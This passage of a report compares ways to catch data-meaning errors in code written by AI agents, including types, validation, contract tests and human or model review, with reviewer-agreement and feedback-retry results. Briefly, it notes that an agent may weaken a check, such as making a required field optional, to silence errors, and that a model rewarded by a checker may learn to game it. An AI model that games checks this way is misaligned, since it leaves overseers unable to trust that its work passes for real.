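Pydantic has discarded the real age and filled in the default. Making `age` required, or configuring Pydantic to forbid unknown fields, turns this into an error.

**Contract tests** check that two parts of a system agree on the data they exchange. A test between `report.py` and `customers.py` would pass, because they share the wrong name, so the test has to include the database:

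```python
def test_average_age(db):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO customers (AGE_YRS) VALUES (30), (50)")
    assert average_age(load_customers(db)) == 40
```

Here `db` is an empty test database that the project creates with the same scripts as the real one. The faulty code returns 0 and the test fails. If the agent writes `age` in the first line of the test, the database rejects it.

The same measures do less well against errors of meaning:

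| Measure | `age` for `AGE_YRS` | Region "SW" for "Southwest" | Cents read as euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the data | Catches it | Catches it if the agent lists all the regions | Misses it unless the prices look odd |
| Generated types | Catch it | Catch it if the schema lists the allowed regions | Miss it, because both are numbers |
| Strict access | Stops at the first real row | Misses it | Misses it |
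| Runtime validation | Stops at the first real row if the field is required | Catches it if the search term also goes through validation | Misses it, because 1250 is a valid price in either unit |
| Contract test | Fails before release | Fails if the test data has real region names | Fails if the test data has real prices and a known total |

An ordinary schema doesn't record a field's units. A team can put the unit in the field's name, as in `price_cents`, or create a type for money that prevents code from mixing units. A separate type for order numbers could likewise prevent code from checking whether `ORD_ID` is above 24,734, since "greater than" has no useful meaning for an identifier. Types can't catch a join that counts three favourites as six, so the team needs a test with a known answer for that.

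These judgements are based on how the tools work rather than on trials with agents, so they don't show how often each measure would prevent a fault. An agent can also weaken a check to get rid of an error message, for example by making a required field optional. A fair trial would give agents the same tasks with and without generated types or validation, then run the finished code on real data and count the wrong answers that nobody noticed.

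### Review by a person or a model

A human reviewer can know things that appear nowhere in the repository, such as that a shop's prices are in cents. A model can review every patch at once, but it has only the information somebody gives it. If it sees only the changed lines, it will have trouble noticing that a new helper duplicates one in another file.

Models are also less reliable than people at judging whether an agent followed the rules. On about 200 of OctoBench's checks, two human experts agreed with each other 91% of the time, while the model's verdicts matched theirs 81.5% of the time on average. The model had marked half of these checks as passes and half as failures. If its errors were split evenly between the two, about one in five of the failures it reported would be wrong.

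Accuracy seems to fall when a verdict depends on what a rule's author meant. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, two separately prompted sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 94% of the missing paths but on only 84% of the import rules that seemed broken. Even when the sessions agreed, both could have been wrong. The paper cites research on more than 350 models which found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a reviewing model may overlook faults that the coding model is likely to make.

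Imperfect reviews can still be useful. Ding and colleagues took the checks that agents had failed, added them to the user's request and had four models try again. The share of tasks in which an agent passed every check rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for GLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax-M2.1 in between. These gains probably overstate the benefit of ordinary review, because the feedback came from the same checklist that graded the second attempt. The experiment also had no group that tried again without feedback. Even with the feedback, more than half of the second attempts failed at least one check.

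Developers could also use such verdicts in training, by rewarding a model for following a project's rules as well as for passing its tests. Ding and colleagues call for training models to follow instructions from several sources, but they didn't train one, so their results don't show whether it would work. A model would also learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. If the reward were the documentation check from He and colleagues, for example, a model could learn to change the documentation every time without making it accurate.
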